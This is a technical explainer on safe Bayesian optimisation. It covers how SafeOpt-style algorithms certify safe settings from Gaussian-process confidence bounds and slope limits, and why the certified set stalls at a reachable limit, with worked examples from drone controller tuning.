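# Why certified safe sets stop growing during cautious exploration

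## Learning from inside a region known to be safe

Safe exploration is the problem of learning how an unknown system behaves by running trials on it, when a single bad trial could do serious harm. Engineers face it when tuning a robot's controller, and doctors face it when choosing patterns of electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries. In one family of methods, the learner (the program that picks the trials) starts with a few settings that people already trust. It may try a new setting only if the measurements so far, combined with assumptions about smoothness, show that the setting is very probably safe. Each trial can enlarge the set of settings certified as safe, but the set can stop growing while much of the safe region is still outside it.

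In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) tuned two adjustable numbers, called gains, in the position controller of a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a four-rotor helicopter. One gain sets how strongly the drone reacts to its distance from the target position, and the other how strongly it reacts to its own speed. The team laid a grid of 10,000 gain pairs over the range from −0.6 to 0.1, deliberately including positive gains, which are certain to crash the drone. They started at (−0.4, −0.4), a pair that flies poorly but stably. In each trial the drone had five seconds to shift its position by one metre, and a score penalised both tracking error and control effort. After 30 trials the procedure had found gains with a fast, smooth response, and no trial had fallen below the safety threshold. An ordinary optimiser of the same statistical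 type would have started at (0.1, 0.1), where its uncertainty was greatest, even though that pair makes the drone unstable.

### The formal problem

Let D be the set of possible settings and f an unknown safety function that assigns a number to each setting x in D. At round t, the learner picks a setting xₜ and receives a noisy measurement yₜ = f(xₜ) + noise. It must keep f(xₜ) ≥ h at every round, where h is the safety threshold. Before the first round, it receives a seed set S₀ of a few settings that satisfy f(x) ≥ h.

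*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) posed the problem with one function as both the measure of safety and the quantity to maximise. In robotics, safety and performance often need separate measures, because a controller with high gains can track its target well on average and still overshoot. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) therefore allowed separate safety functions, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle along the robot's path.

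The learner needs both a seed set and some assumption of smoothness. Without a seed, the first trial may break the robot, as Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019) point out in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*. The smoothness assumption lets a measurement at one setting provide information about others; otherwise the learner could repeat its seed trials forever and never be able to certify a new one as safe. Most work treated the need for smoothness as obvious, but *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) proved a version of it for systems that move from state to state. Once a safe zone is as large as the current model of the system permits, it can grow only if data from inside the zone improve the model outside it, which requires some continuity assumption.

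The seed's performance must also exceed the safety threshold by some margin. In the drone experiment, the threshold had to be below the starting controller's performance, because otherwise the learner could not have certified any of the neighbouring gains.

### Gaussian processes and confidence intervals

Most of these methods express smoothness through a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the values of f at any finite list of settings have a joint Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. A prior mean, usually zero, and a kernel k(x, x′) define the process. The kernel gives the covariance between the values of f at x and x′. Typical kernels decrease with distance, so f tends to have similar values at nearby settings and nearly independent values at distant ones. The length-scale determines how quickly the similarity fades. For the drone it was 0.05, on the assumption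 that changing a gain by 0.05 to 0.1 can alter performance a great deal.

After t measurements the distribution is again Gaussian at every setting, with a posterior mean μₜ(x) and a posterior standard deviation σₜ(x):

μₜ(x) = kₜ(x)ᵀ (Kₜ + s²I)⁻¹ y

σₜ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₜ(x)ᵀ (Kₜ + s²I)⁻¹ kₜ(x)

Here y is the list of measurements, kₜ(x) the list of covariances between x and the measured settings, Kₜ the table of covariances among those settings, s² the noise variance and I the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements. The variance starts at its prior value k(x, x) and falls by an amount that depends on which settings were measured, not on the values measured there.

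The confidence interval at x runs from the lower confidence bound, μ(x) − βσ(x), to the upper confidence bound, μ(x) + βσ(x). Here β is the confidence multiplier, which some papers write as √β.

A small calculation shows how far from the measured setting one trial can certify safety. Suppose the prior mean and the threshold are both 0, the prior standard deviation is 1, and a noise-free trial returns the value 1. At a setting whose correlation with the measured one is k, the posterior mean is k and the posterior standard deviation is √(1 − k²). With β = 2, the lower bound stays above the threshold only where k is at least 0.894. With the drone's kernel and length-scale, the correlation stays that high up to a distance of about 0.016, or two steps on the grid of gain pairs. Farther out, the interval soon widens back to the prior range of −2 to 2, so the trial gives no evidence that settings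 there are safe.

### Slope limits and complexity limits

A safety guarantee needs more than a plausible-looking interval. It needs a limit on how wildly f can behave, and the literature uses two.

The Lipschitz constant L limits the slope of f: |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′), where d is the distance between the two settings. If f(x) exceeds the threshold by 0.3 and L is 2, every setting within 0.15 of x is safe. L is easy to understand and relate to engineering experience, but Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, note that finding a valid value for a real machine is not trivial. They suggest using a sensitivity analysis or a simulation. The drone team did not use L and certified settings from the Gaussian-process intervals alone.

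The other limit is on the function's complexity relative to the kernel. Each kernel generates a family of functions, the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), whose members are weighted sums of kernel-shaped bumps and limits of such sums. The RKHS norm measures how much weight a function needs. Suppose the kernel's prior variance is 1 and a function equals +1 at one setting and −1 at another. If the two settings are uncorrelated, two bumps with weights +1 and −1 suffice, and the norm is about 1.4. If their correlation is 0.9, the bumps nearly cancel, so the weights must rise to +10 and −10, and the norm is about 4.5. Rapid variation increases the norm, and so does height. The RKHS norm bound B is the assumed ceiling on the norm of f.

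The two limits are related because a norm of at most B implies a Lipschitz constant of B, a result Turchetta and colleagues use, provided that distance is defined by the kernel as d(x, x′) = √(k(x, x) − 2k(x, x′) + k(x′, x′)). At a correlation of 0.9 this distance is about 0.45, and dividing a drop of 2 by it gives the earlier figure of 4.5.

B matters because it enters the confidence multiplier. For a single fixed setting, two standard deviations is a familiar choice. The safety argument, however, needs the true function to lie inside the interval at all settings and in all rounds at once. Berkenkamp and colleagues, building on a theorem by Chowdhury and Gopalan, obtain this with probability at least 1 − δ by choosing

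β = B + 4s √(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)),

where s now bounds the size of the noise and γ is the most information that the measurements taken so far could have carried about f, had the learner placed them in the best possible way. The result assumes nothing random about f. An adversary could have chosen it, so long as its norm stays below B.

In practice, most applications of the safe variety fix the multiplier by rule of thumb, often at 2 or 3, according to a review by Stenger and colleagues of 110 hardware studies of this kind of tuning. That may still produce usefully cautious behaviour, but the theorem often no longer applies. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, measured how often the rule of thumb fails. They drew 100 random functions with a norm of 10, generated 10,000 noisy data sets for each, and checked whether the interval with β = 2 contained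 the entire function. On average it failed for 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets, with enormous differences between functions. The test was severe, since the data covered only a quarter of the range on which they checked the interval, but safe exploration depends on inference beyond the data.

Choosing the norm bound B properly is also hard. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the RKHS norm and found none that lets engineers derive B from the knowledge they realistically have.

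### Pessimism and optimism

A learner with an interval at every setting can act on either end of it. Pessimism means acting only where the lower bound is at or above h. The certified safe set, also called the pessimistic safe set, contains the settings that pass this test directly and those to which a slope limit extends the proof from a neighbour. Optimism means acting where the upper bound looks good. The optimistic safe set contains every setting that would be safe in the best case the data and assumptions still allow. Settings in the optimistic set but not the pessimistic one are undecided.

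Ordinary exploration is optimistic because an optimistic learner corrects its own mistakes, though only after some bad trials. The standard algorithm, GP-UCB (Gaussian-process upper confidence bound), always tries the setting with the highest upper bound. If the setting turns out well, the learner has found a good one. If it turns out badly, the confidence interval there shrinks, the upper bound drops and the search moves elsewhere. Sui and colleagues ran GP-UCB on film ratings for a viewer who had given *Return of the Jedi* top marks, using the average of all ratings as the threshold. Its fourth suggestion, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, fell below the threshold. A bad film suggestion is only a nuisance, but applied to a drone, the same rule picks the corner that ends in a crash.

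Pessimism prevents bad trials but makes learning circular. The learner can collect data only inside the certified set, and the set can grow only through those data. The best behaviour may lie outside the initial set, as *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) observes about robots and other agents that learn whole policies (rules for choosing actions). Recent methods still have this limitation. The algorithm in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) expands the certified set with much less computation than its baseline, but it still confines the agent to that set.

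### What counts as safe

"Safe" has several meanings in this field. The weakest requires only that the final setting respect the limits and accepts violations along the way, which is how Stenger and colleagues define constrained optimisation. This is reasonable if a crash wastes only one run.

Another kind of guarantee limits average cost. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list a ceiling on expected total cost as one of the most popular formulations. A policy that incurs no cost on nearly every run can meet this ceiling and still occasionally cause a disaster. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this definition and states that it does not limit the cost of every individual trajectory. Its theorem holds with high probability in every episode of learning, but it bounds only the expected cost in each one.

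A strict safety guarantee requires the constraint to hold at every time step, even during learning. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) connects this guarantee with planetary exploration and healthcare. In its purest form it requires certainty, which confidence intervals from noisy data cannot provide. Methods that build certified safe sets therefore guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, f(xₜ) ≥ h at every trial in the run. This is stronger than guaranteeing each trial separately with the same probability. If each of 30 independent trials were safe with probability 99 per cent, the chance of at least one failure would still be about 26 per cent.

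The safe set stops growing because the safety guarantee must hold at every step. A learner that had to meet the safety requirement only on average, or only in its final answer, could test points whose safety is still undecided.

### Three kinds of stall

A stall is a period in which sampling continues but the certified safe set does not grow. Every stall looks like the same flat line on a plot of the set's size against the number of trials, but a stall can have any of three quite different causes.

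A safe set that has stopped growing may only need more trials. SafeOpt, the algorithm of Sui and colleagues, proceeds in stages during which the set stays fixed, sometimes for many rounds, until there is enough evidence to certify an addition to it. Noise lengthens these stages. The drone team assumed measurement noise with twice the standard deviation of the prior, and under that assumption it takes twelve trials at a single gain pair to halve the uncertainty there.

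Growth may also stop early because the algorithm samples poorly or its parameters are badly chosen. Sui and colleagues tested a simple variant of GP-UCB that picks the highest upper bound among certified settings only. In some runs it never expanded the set from low-scoring settings near the edge, just above the threshold, and remained stuck at a local optimum. Even with a good sampling rule, a value of B far above the true norm makes every interval so wide that the algorithm can end up "getting stuck", as Fiedler and colleagues put it. In such cases, more trials with the same rule and parameters may not help, but a better rule or a tighter bound that is still valid would restart growth.

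Finally, the safe set may have reached a limit that more data cannot extend. For a given seed, slope limit and measurement accuracy, there are settings that no algorithm can certify, however it samples. The safe settings that can be certified form the reachable safe set. For systems that move from state to state, Yang and colleagues describe the corresponding end state as an equilibrium, in which the zone cannot expand under the current model and data from inside the zone cannot make the model more precise. There may still be safe settings outside the zone, but reaching them takes knowledge from another source, such as an additional seed among them or a stronger assumption about f that happens to be true.

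## How SafeOpt grows a certified set and where it must stop

The idea of a reachable safe set comes from Sui and colleagues' analysis of SafeOpt. Many later methods build on SafeOpt, and Stenger and colleagues call its use of confidence bounds the most popular approach to identifying safe settings. SafeOpt works on a finite list of settings D. The user supplies a Gaussian-process prior, a Lipschitz constant L, a seed set S₀ and a safety threshold h. The algorithm then repeatedly updates its confidence intervals, works out which settings they certify, and tries one of those settings.

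### One round of the algorithm

For example, let the settings be the points 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Let the safety function be f(x) = 1 − x and the threshold h = 0, so that every setting is safe. The learner does not know this formula, but it knows that 0 is safe and that f changes by at most L = 2 per unit of distance, which is twice the true rate of change.

Each round starts from the interval that the Gaussian process gives at every setting, μ(x) ± βσ(x). SafeOpt keeps only the part of it that overlaps with the intervals of all earlier rounds:

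Cₜ(x) = Cₜ₋₁(x) ∩ [μₜ₋₁(x) ± βσₜ₋₁(x)]

At each setting, SafeOpt keeps only the overlap between the old interval and the new one. If the old interval ran from 0.3 to 0.9 and the new one runs from 0.2 to 0.7, it keeps 0.3 to 0.7. This does not weaken the safety guarantee, which already requires the true function to lie inside every interval in every round, and therefore inside their overlap. As a result, the lower bound ℓₜ(x) never falls, the upper bound uₜ(x) never rises, and the width wₜ(x) = uₜ(x) − ℓₜ(x) never grows, so a setting stays certified once SafeOpt has certified it. Before the first trial, the interval at a seed runs from h upwards, and the interval at every other setting is unbounded.

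The certified safe set Sₜ consists of every setting x′ in D for which some x in the previous set Sₜ₋₁ satisfies

ℓₜ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h.

The test assumes that f has its lowest possible value at x and falls as steeply as L permits on the way to x′. In the example, suppose a few trials at 0 give an interval from 0.7 to 1.2 for f(0). At a slope of 2, f needs a distance of at least 0.35 to fall from 0.7 to 0, so the test certifies 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

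SafeOpt next looks for expanders, certified settings whose measurement, if favourable, would certify at least one new setting. It finds them by running the same test with the upper bound in place of the lower one. For each certified x it counts the settings x′ outside Sₜ with

uₜ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h,

and every x with a count of at least one goes into the set of expanders, Gₜ. Suppose that the interval at 0.3 runs from 0.1 to 1.1. If f were really 1.1 there, the slope limit would prove everything within 0.55 safe. The five points from 0.4 to 0.8 could then follow, so 0.3 is an expander. The optimism in this step is harmless, since it only helps SafeOpt choose among settings that have already passed the pessimistic test.

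SafeOpt also has to find a good setting, not just expand the certified set. It collects the potential maximisers, Mₜ, which are the certified settings whose upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound in the certified set. Any other certified setting is ruled out as a maximiser, because its upper bound is below another certified setting's lower bound. In the example, the highest lower bound is 0.7, at 0. The upper bound at 0.3 is 1.1, so 0.3 is a potential maximiser as well as an expander.

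Finally, SafeOpt tries the setting with the widest interval among all the expanders and potential maximisers. The interval is 1.0 wide at 0.3 and 0.5 wide at 0. If the intervals at the points between them have intermediate widths, SafeOpt next tries 0.3, on the edge of the certified set.

### Why growth comes in stages

Most trials do not enlarge the certified set. In the example, the lower bound at the point 0.3 is 0.1, and the slope limit can certify the point 0.4 as soon as that bound reaches 0.2. A trial that raises the bound only to 0.19 leaves the set unchanged.

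A stage is the period between two expansions of the certified set. During a stage, the sets Gₜ and Mₜ can only lose members, because falling upper bounds disqualify some expanders and the rising best lower bound disqualifies some potential maximisers. Both sets may grow again when new settings are certified, since those settings have wide intervals. Some trials in a stage go to potential maximisers deep inside the certified set. These trials help locate the optimum but may do little to expand the set.

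### The reachable safe set

To say how far this process can go, Sui and colleagues define an operator that performs one step of ideal expansion. Let S be a set of safe settings, and suppose the learner knows f everywhere in S to within an error of ε. Then

Rε(S) = S ∪ {x in D : some x′ in S satisfies f(x′) − ε − L · d(x′, x) ≥ h}.

This operator applies the certification test with the true value minus ε in place of the lower confidence bound. Applying it to the seed set gives all the settings the learner could certify after learning the seeds' values to accuracy ε. Applying it again gives those the learner could certify after studying the enlarged set to the same accuracy. Repeating this indefinitely gives the closure R̄ε(S₀), called the reachable safe set. Computing this set requires knowing f, so it is used as a benchmark in the analysis but not in the algorithm. When there are several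 safety functions, Berkenkamp and colleagues require a setting to pass the test for each one, though the test may rely on different neighbours for different functions.

Let ε = 0.2 in the example and, for the moment, let x be any real number. At the seed, f is 1. Subtracting the error leaves 0.8, which at slope 2 certifies a distance of 0.4, so the certified edge moves from 0 to 0.4. There f is 0.6, which leaves 0.4 after the error and certifies another 0.2. The edge moves to 0.6, then to 0.7, then to 0.75, and each step covers half of the remaining distance to 0.8. After n steps the edge is at 0.8 × (1 − 2⁻ⁿ), so it approaches 0.8 but never passes it, although the points up to 1 are safe. Between 0.8 and 1, f exceeds the threshold by less than ε, so an error of ε could account for the whole margin.

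On the grid with spacing 0.1, expansion ends even earlier. The edge moves to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 as before. At 0.7 the true value is 0.3, and subtracting the error leaves 0.1. That is enough to certify points up to 0.05 away, which is half the distance to the next grid point. The reachable safe set is therefore 0 to 0.7, and it excludes three safe points, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0.

The grid also shows that growth slows before it ends. To certify any point, the learner needs a lower bound of at least 0.2 at the point just before it, because f might fall by 0.2 between the two. The less the true value at that previous point exceeds 0.2, the more accurate the learner's estimate there must be. The last column of the table gives the number of trials at the previous point that guarantee the required accuracy, for a prior standard deviation of 1, a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and a confidence multiplier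 of 2, provided the confidence interval contains the true value. This number ignores information from measurements at other points.

| Point to certify | True value at the previous point | Largest error that still certifies it | Trials at the previous point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | no finite number |
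| 1.0 | 0.1 | none | impossible |

The process ends at 0.7 with ε = 0.2 and at 0.8 with ε = 0.1. It could reach 0.9 only with a perfect measurement, and even then it could not reach 1.0.

SafeOpt cannot always distinguish a long pause, like the sixteen trials before 0.8, from the endless one before 0.9. The upper bound at 0.8 never falls below the true value of 0.2, which is just enough for 0.8 to count as an expander, so 0.8 would remain an expander for ever without producing an expansion. This is one reason to stop a run at a chosen accuracy, ε. SafeOpt does not use ε to select trials, but the user can end the run once the interval at every expander and potential maximiser is no wider than ε.

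### The theorem and its proof

The main theorem of Sui and colleagues assumes that f obeys the slope limit L and the RKHS norm bound B, that the noise is bounded, that the seeds are safe and that the confidence multiplier is large enough for the intervals to hold in all rounds at once. The user chooses an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ. Write f*ε for the highest value of f in the reachable safe set R̄ε(S₀), and x̂ₜ for the certified setting with the highest lower bound after t rounds. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, two statements hold together:

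- f(xₜ) ≥ h in every round t;
- f(x̂ₜ) ≥ f*ε − ε in every round from t* onwards.

The number t* is the smallest that satisfies

t* / (β² γ) ≥ C · (|R̄₀(S₀)| + 1) / ε², with C = 8 / log(1 + s⁻²).

Here s is the noise level, β is the confidence multiplier, and γ is the information limit in the formula for β, with β and γ both taken at round t*. The term |R̄₀(S₀)| is the number of settings that a learner with perfect measurements could certify. Halving ε quadruples the right-hand side. Since β and γ usually grow with the number of rounds, the bound on the number of trials grows by more than a factor of four.

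Berkenkamp and colleagues give the full proof for the version with several safety functions. It starts with a single stage, during which the certified set stays fixed and the group of expanders and potential maximisers can only shrink. SafeOpt always measures the widest interval in this group. Each measurement of a wide interval provides information about f, and the total information available is limited. After n rounds, the widest interval in the group is therefore no wider than √(Cβ²γ/n). If the stage lasts long enough, every width in the group falls to ε or below.

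Suppose this has happened and the ideal operator could still add some setting x to the certified set. Then some certified x′ satisfies f(x′) − ε − L · d(x′, x) ≥ h. The upper bound at x′ is at least f(x′), so x′ is an expander and its interval is no wider than ε. Its lower bound is therefore at least f(x′) − ε, which is enough to certify x. So a stage cannot last beyond this point while the operator can still add a setting. If the set no longer grows, it already contains all of R̄ε(S₀).

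The number of stages is also limited. As long as the intervals contain the true function, their lower bounds do not exceed it, so the certified set never leaves R̄₀(S₀). Each expansion adds at least one setting, so the number of expansions cannot exceed the number of settings in R̄₀(S₀). The extra 1 in the formula accounts for a last stage without growth, by the end of which the intervals at the potential maximisers are narrow enough to pick a near-optimal one.

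The proof shows that the final set contains R̄ε(S₀) and lies within R̄₀(S₀). In the example, SafeOpt will certify at least 0 to 0.7 and at most 0 to 0.9.

t* is a poor forecast of how long a real run will take. With the table's noise and multiplier, the formula gives more than 4,000 rounds for this grid of eleven points, and the theorem requires a larger multiplier, which would raise the number further. Yet twelve trials, four each at 0, 0.4 and 0.6, are enough to certify everything up to 0.7. The gap arises because the proof allows for the case in which every expansion adds a single setting and takes a full stage. A finer grid makes the bound looser. With a spacing of 0.01, the reachable edge moves from 0.7 to 0.79, but the factor |R̄₀(S₀)| + 1 rises from 11 to 101, even though a measurement at one point then provides nearly as much information about its neighbours as about the point itself.

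### The case for a limit on every algorithm

Sui and colleagues claim that no algorithm that can learn f only up to ε will ever certify a setting outside R̄ε(S₀), so the limit would not be specific to SafeOpt. They call this easy to see and give no proof, but a second function, g, supplies one. In the example, g runs exactly 0.2 below f from 0 to 0.7 and then falls at slope 2, crossing the threshold at 0.75 and reaching −0.1 at 0.8. On the certified set, g is positive and stays within 0.2 of f, and it never breaks the slope limit. A learner that knows f only to within 0.2 therefore cannot rule g out. If it certified 0.8 on this evidence, it would be wrong whenever g was the true function.

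The same construction works in general. For a certified set S that the operator can no longer enlarge, define

g(z) = the largest value of f(x′) − ε − L · d(x′, z) over all x′ in S.

The function g obeys the slope limit, equals f − ε on S, and lies below h at every setting outside S. The learner also knows that f is at least h throughout S. Raising g to h wherever it falls short there does not certify any new setting, because a value of exactly h at one setting cannot guarantee a value of at least h at another. The conclusion therefore holds for any sampling method. It depends on three premises that are not equally firm, about accuracy, where the data come from, and how a value at one setting limits the values at others.

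**Accuracy.** The argument supposes that the learner knows f only to within ε. Noise makes this true at any given moment, but more trials reduce ε, and the boundary then moves outwards from R̄ε(S₀) towards R̄₀(S₀). On the continuous line of the example, enough trials would bring the learner arbitrarily close to 1. On the grid, they would add only one further point, 0.8. This premise therefore describes what a learner can achieve with a given budget of trials. R̄₀(S₀) is a firmer limit because more sampling can't change it.

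SafeOpt takes measurements only at certified settings, but it can also use knowledge from elsewhere, most simply an extra seed. Berkenkamp and colleagues also consider contexts, which are outside conditions such as battery level or weather that affect the robot but that the learner does not control. If the kernel treats behaviour under two contexts as correlated, trials under one give information about the other. In their illustration, the first six trials, all under one context, enlarge the certified set under a second context that the learner has not yet encountered. This requires an additional assumption, since the certification is only as reliable as the supposed correlation.

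**Generalisation by slope alone.** The function g rules out certifying 0.8 because it is compatible with everything the learner is supposed to know, which for uncertified settings is only the slope limit. But SafeOpt's learner also assumes a kernel and a norm bound, and g may well violate them.

Sui and colleagues point out the consequence themselves. In a variant of the algorithm, a setting x′ also counts as safe if its own lower confidence bound is at or above h. The test becomes

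max{ℓₜ(x) − L · d(x, x′), ℓₜ(x′)} ≥ h.

The slope test relies on one certified neighbour at a time, whereas the Gaussian process combines all the measurements and can detect a trend in them. Suppose the kernel in the example permitted only straight lines, and the learner knew f to within 0.05 at 0 and at 0.7. At 0.9, every line compatible with those two values would be within 0.079 of the true value, 0.1. The lower bound there would be about 0.02, so 0.9 would be certified safe. The slope test could not certify 0.9 without perfect accuracy. The gain comes entirely from assuming that f is straight, and if f bent downwards after 0.7, as g does, the certificate would be false.

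With the kernels that engineers commonly use, the Gaussian-process intervals widen quickly away from the data, so the slope limit may certify more in some places. The variant uses the higher of the two bounds.

Sui and colleagues can still prove a version of their theorem for it, with the number of all settings in D replacing |R̄₀(S₀)| + 1. This bound is weaker because the certified set may now leave R̄₀(S₀), so the proof can no longer use the size of that set to count expansions. They add that one can set L to infinity in practice, which switches off the slope test, as in the drone experiment. Berkenkamp and colleagues dropped L because a badly chosen value makes the algorithm either too cautious or unsafe. They prove that the resulting algorithm is still safe with high probability, but say that it is difficult to prove full exploration of the reachable set. Without L, the certified set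 can therefore grow beyond R̄₀(S₀), but it is no longer guaranteed to fill R̄ε(S₀). Their version also uses each round's intervals without intersecting them with earlier ones, so a certified setting can in principle lose its certificate later.

### Redrawing the limit

*Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2024) defines the reachable set by what the Gaussian process can infer, which makes sense if the Gaussian process does the certifying. The definition needs no Lipschitz constant. A new setting is reachable in one step if the Gaussian process would certify it after every data set whose intervals contain the true safety function and whose uncertainty is at most ε throughout the current set. Repeating this step from the seed gives the new benchmark set, and the paper proves that, for a finite list of settings, its algorithm eventually certifies the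 whole benchmark set. This set is a guaranteed minimum because it includes only settings that every such data set would certify, so a particular run may certify more.

*Transductive Active Learning* (2024) determines which settings can be reached using what it calls irreducible uncertainty, the uncertainty that would remain at a setting outside the certified set even after unlimited sampling inside it. A setting is reachable if its true safety value exceeds the threshold by at least the confidence multiplier times the sum of its irreducible uncertainty and a tolerance ε. The convergence proof has the same structure as SafeOpt's. It shows that within a fixed number of rounds, either the set grows or the uncertainty at the settings of interest comes within ε of its irreducible level. In the second case, further sampling inside the set would reveal almost nothing more about the settings outside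 it.

Knowing that safety is monotone in one variable can remove this limit. Losalka and Scarlett (2022), in *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, study problems in which lowering one variable, such as the dose in a drug trial, reduces the risk. They reverse the usual convention, so that safety means staying below a toxicity threshold. Toxicity never decreases as the dose rises, and a dose of zero is safe for every type of patient. If toxicity is also continuous, every safe combination of dose and patient type is reachable, because all doses smaller than a safe dose are safe too. A learner can switch to an unfamiliar type of patient by returning to zero and raising the dose again, so it never has to test an unsafe dose on the way. For general functions, such a safe route may not exist.

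Losalka and Scarlett also describe 2021 work by Amani and colleagues, who looked for conditions under which sampling only the seed set, often enough, would certify a region containing the best safe setting overall. The idea resembles the straight-line calculation above, in which two well-measured points determined the rest of the line. According to Losalka and Scarlett, the approach needs careful assumptions about the seed set that depend strongly on the kernel, and it appears to suit linear and polynomial kernels best. Those kernels describe functions with a fixed number of unknown coefficients, which a learner can estimate from samples in a small region. With more flexible kernels, samples from a small region don't determine how f behaves farther away.

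The claim that no algorithm can do better is therefore correct for a learner that knows only a limit on the slope. A learner that knows more has a different limit, which may be wider or may coincide with the whole safe region. It cannot get that extra knowledge from the certified set, because measurements there cannot distinguish g from f.

### The best reachable point and the best safe point

SafeOpt's second guarantee compares its answer with f*ε, the best value in the reachable safe set. It does not guarantee anything relative to the best value among all safe settings, which may be higher. The two values are the same in the example so far, because f is highest at the seed. They can differ when performance and safety are separate functions, as they are for Berkenkamp and colleagues. If the safety function is still 1 − x but performance is x, the best settings are the riskiest. The best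 safe point on the grid is then 1.0, with a performance of 1, while the best reachable point for ε = 0.2 is 0.7. The theorem allows a further error of ε in the choice among reachable points, so it guarantees a performance of only 0.5.

Both quantities are called an optimum, so a report that an algorithm "converges to the safe optimum" can mean either. Berkenkamp and colleagues state that their benchmark leaves out some settings that satisfy the constraints. Bottero and colleagues write that finding the global safe optimum is in general impossible without ever trying an unsafe setting, and they aim for the best reachable value instead. The way experiments are scored can hide the difference. Sui and colleagues measured regret, the shortfall from the best possible result, against the best value reachable with perfect measurements. On that scale, a safe learner can have zero regret while better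 safe settings exist elsewhere. The unconstrained GP-UCB algorithm, which could leave the reachable set, achieved negative regret.

The seed determines the set over which the learner optimises. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), which applies these methods to mobile networks, warns that with a poorly chosen seed and a conservative exploration parameter, the algorithm may fail to explore beyond the seed. If so, it will converge to the best point in the region it has explored. This looks like success to an engineer because the intervals are narrow, the recommendation no longer changes, and no trial has been unsafe.

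### The benchmark in recent methods

The construction has changed little in ten years. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) replaces the learner's method for obtaining confidence bounds but keeps the certified set, the potential maximisers and the expanders. Its proof that each iteration is safe relies on every trial lying in the certified set.

*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) drops two assumptions that most safe methods make, that extreme measurement errors are very rare and that the noise is equally strong at every setting. Real sensors often break both. The paper's algorithm instead requires a noise distribution from which a computer can draw samples. In each round it draws many simulated errors, takes the largest as a bound on the real one, and builds the confidence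 intervals from these bounds. In a synthetic test with noise that varied between settings and often produced extreme errors, a standard safe method tried an unsafe setting, while the new algorithm explored more cautiously and stayed safe.

Their algorithm still has the same limit as SafeOpt. Their operator adds x to S if some x′ in S has a true safety value that stays at or above the threshold after subtracting the accuracy and the greatest possible fall between the two settings. The only difference is that they compute the greatest fall from the RKHS norm and the kernel's own measure of distance instead of a separate Lipschitz constant. They repeat the operator to obtain the reachable set, and prove that the returned setting comes within the chosen accuracy of the best value in that set. The formula for t* also has the same form, with |R̄₀(S₀)| + 1 in the numerator and the square of the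 accuracy in the denominator. The reason they give for the limit applies to SafeOpt too: since exploration never leaves the safe set, one can only hope to find the best setting within a subset of the domain.

Their result also exposes an easily overlooked assumption in the original theorem, that t* is finite. More rounds bring more data but also a larger confidence multiplier. Tokmak and colleagues note that t* can be finite only if the multiplier grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, and they do not prove that it does. Their multiplier includes the length of a vector with one noise bound per round. Even if those bounds stayed constant, that length would grow as the square root of the number of rounds, the fastest rate allowed, and adversarial noise could make it grow faster. When they tuned a simulated Franka Emika robot arm for 200 rounds, growth stayed within the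 limit and no trial was unsafe. For noise in general, their algorithm keeps its safety guarantee but does not guarantee that the certified set will fill the reachable one within a finite number of rounds.

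## How wide intervals and steep slope bounds hold the set back

In the running example, f(x) = 1 − x on a grid with spacing 0.1, the learner assumed a slope limit of L = 2 and certified everything up to 0.7. Suppose the engineer is less sure of the slope and enters L = 10. The limit is still valid, since the true slope is 1. But at slope 10 the function could fall by 1 between the seed and the next grid point, so the learner can certify that point only if its lower bound at the seed is at least 1. The true value there is exactly 1, and noisy trials always leave the lower bound below that, so the learner never certifies anything beyond the seed, however long it samples. Intermediate values of L stop expansion partway. With an accuracy of ε = 0.2, it ends at 0.4 for L = 5 and at 0.1 for L = 8.

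The set stops growing early partly because of the grid. If x could be any real number, L = 10 would slow the expansion, but the edge would still approach 0.8. Each ideal step would cover a tenth of the remaining distance, compared with half under L = 2, so the edge would need 20 steps to pass 0.7, whereas under L = 2 it reaches 0.7 in three. On a grid, growth stops as soon as a step is shorter than the spacing. With a spacing of 0.01, a learner using L = 10 stops at 0.71.

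A finer grid adds few settings when there is one parameter but a great many when there are several. Going from 11 to 101 values per parameter raises the number of settings from 121 to about 10,000 for two parameters, and from 1.8 million to about a trillion for six. Fiedler and colleagues consider SafeOpt-type algorithms impractical above about three dimensions.

### How many standard deviations a proof requires

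A large confidence multiplier also holds the set back, because it pushes down the lower bound from which certification starts. The original SafeOpt analysis took its multiplier from a 2010 theorem by Srinivas and colleagues. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) gives the formula as

β = 2B + 300γ ln³(t/δ),

where B is the norm bound, γ the information gain, t the round and δ the permitted probability of failure. Take B = 1, γ = 5, t = 10 and δ = 0.05. The logarithm is about 5.3 and its cube about 149, so β is about 223,000. Under this convention, which *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) also follows, the interval uses the square root of β. It therefore extends about 472 standard deviations to each side of the mean.

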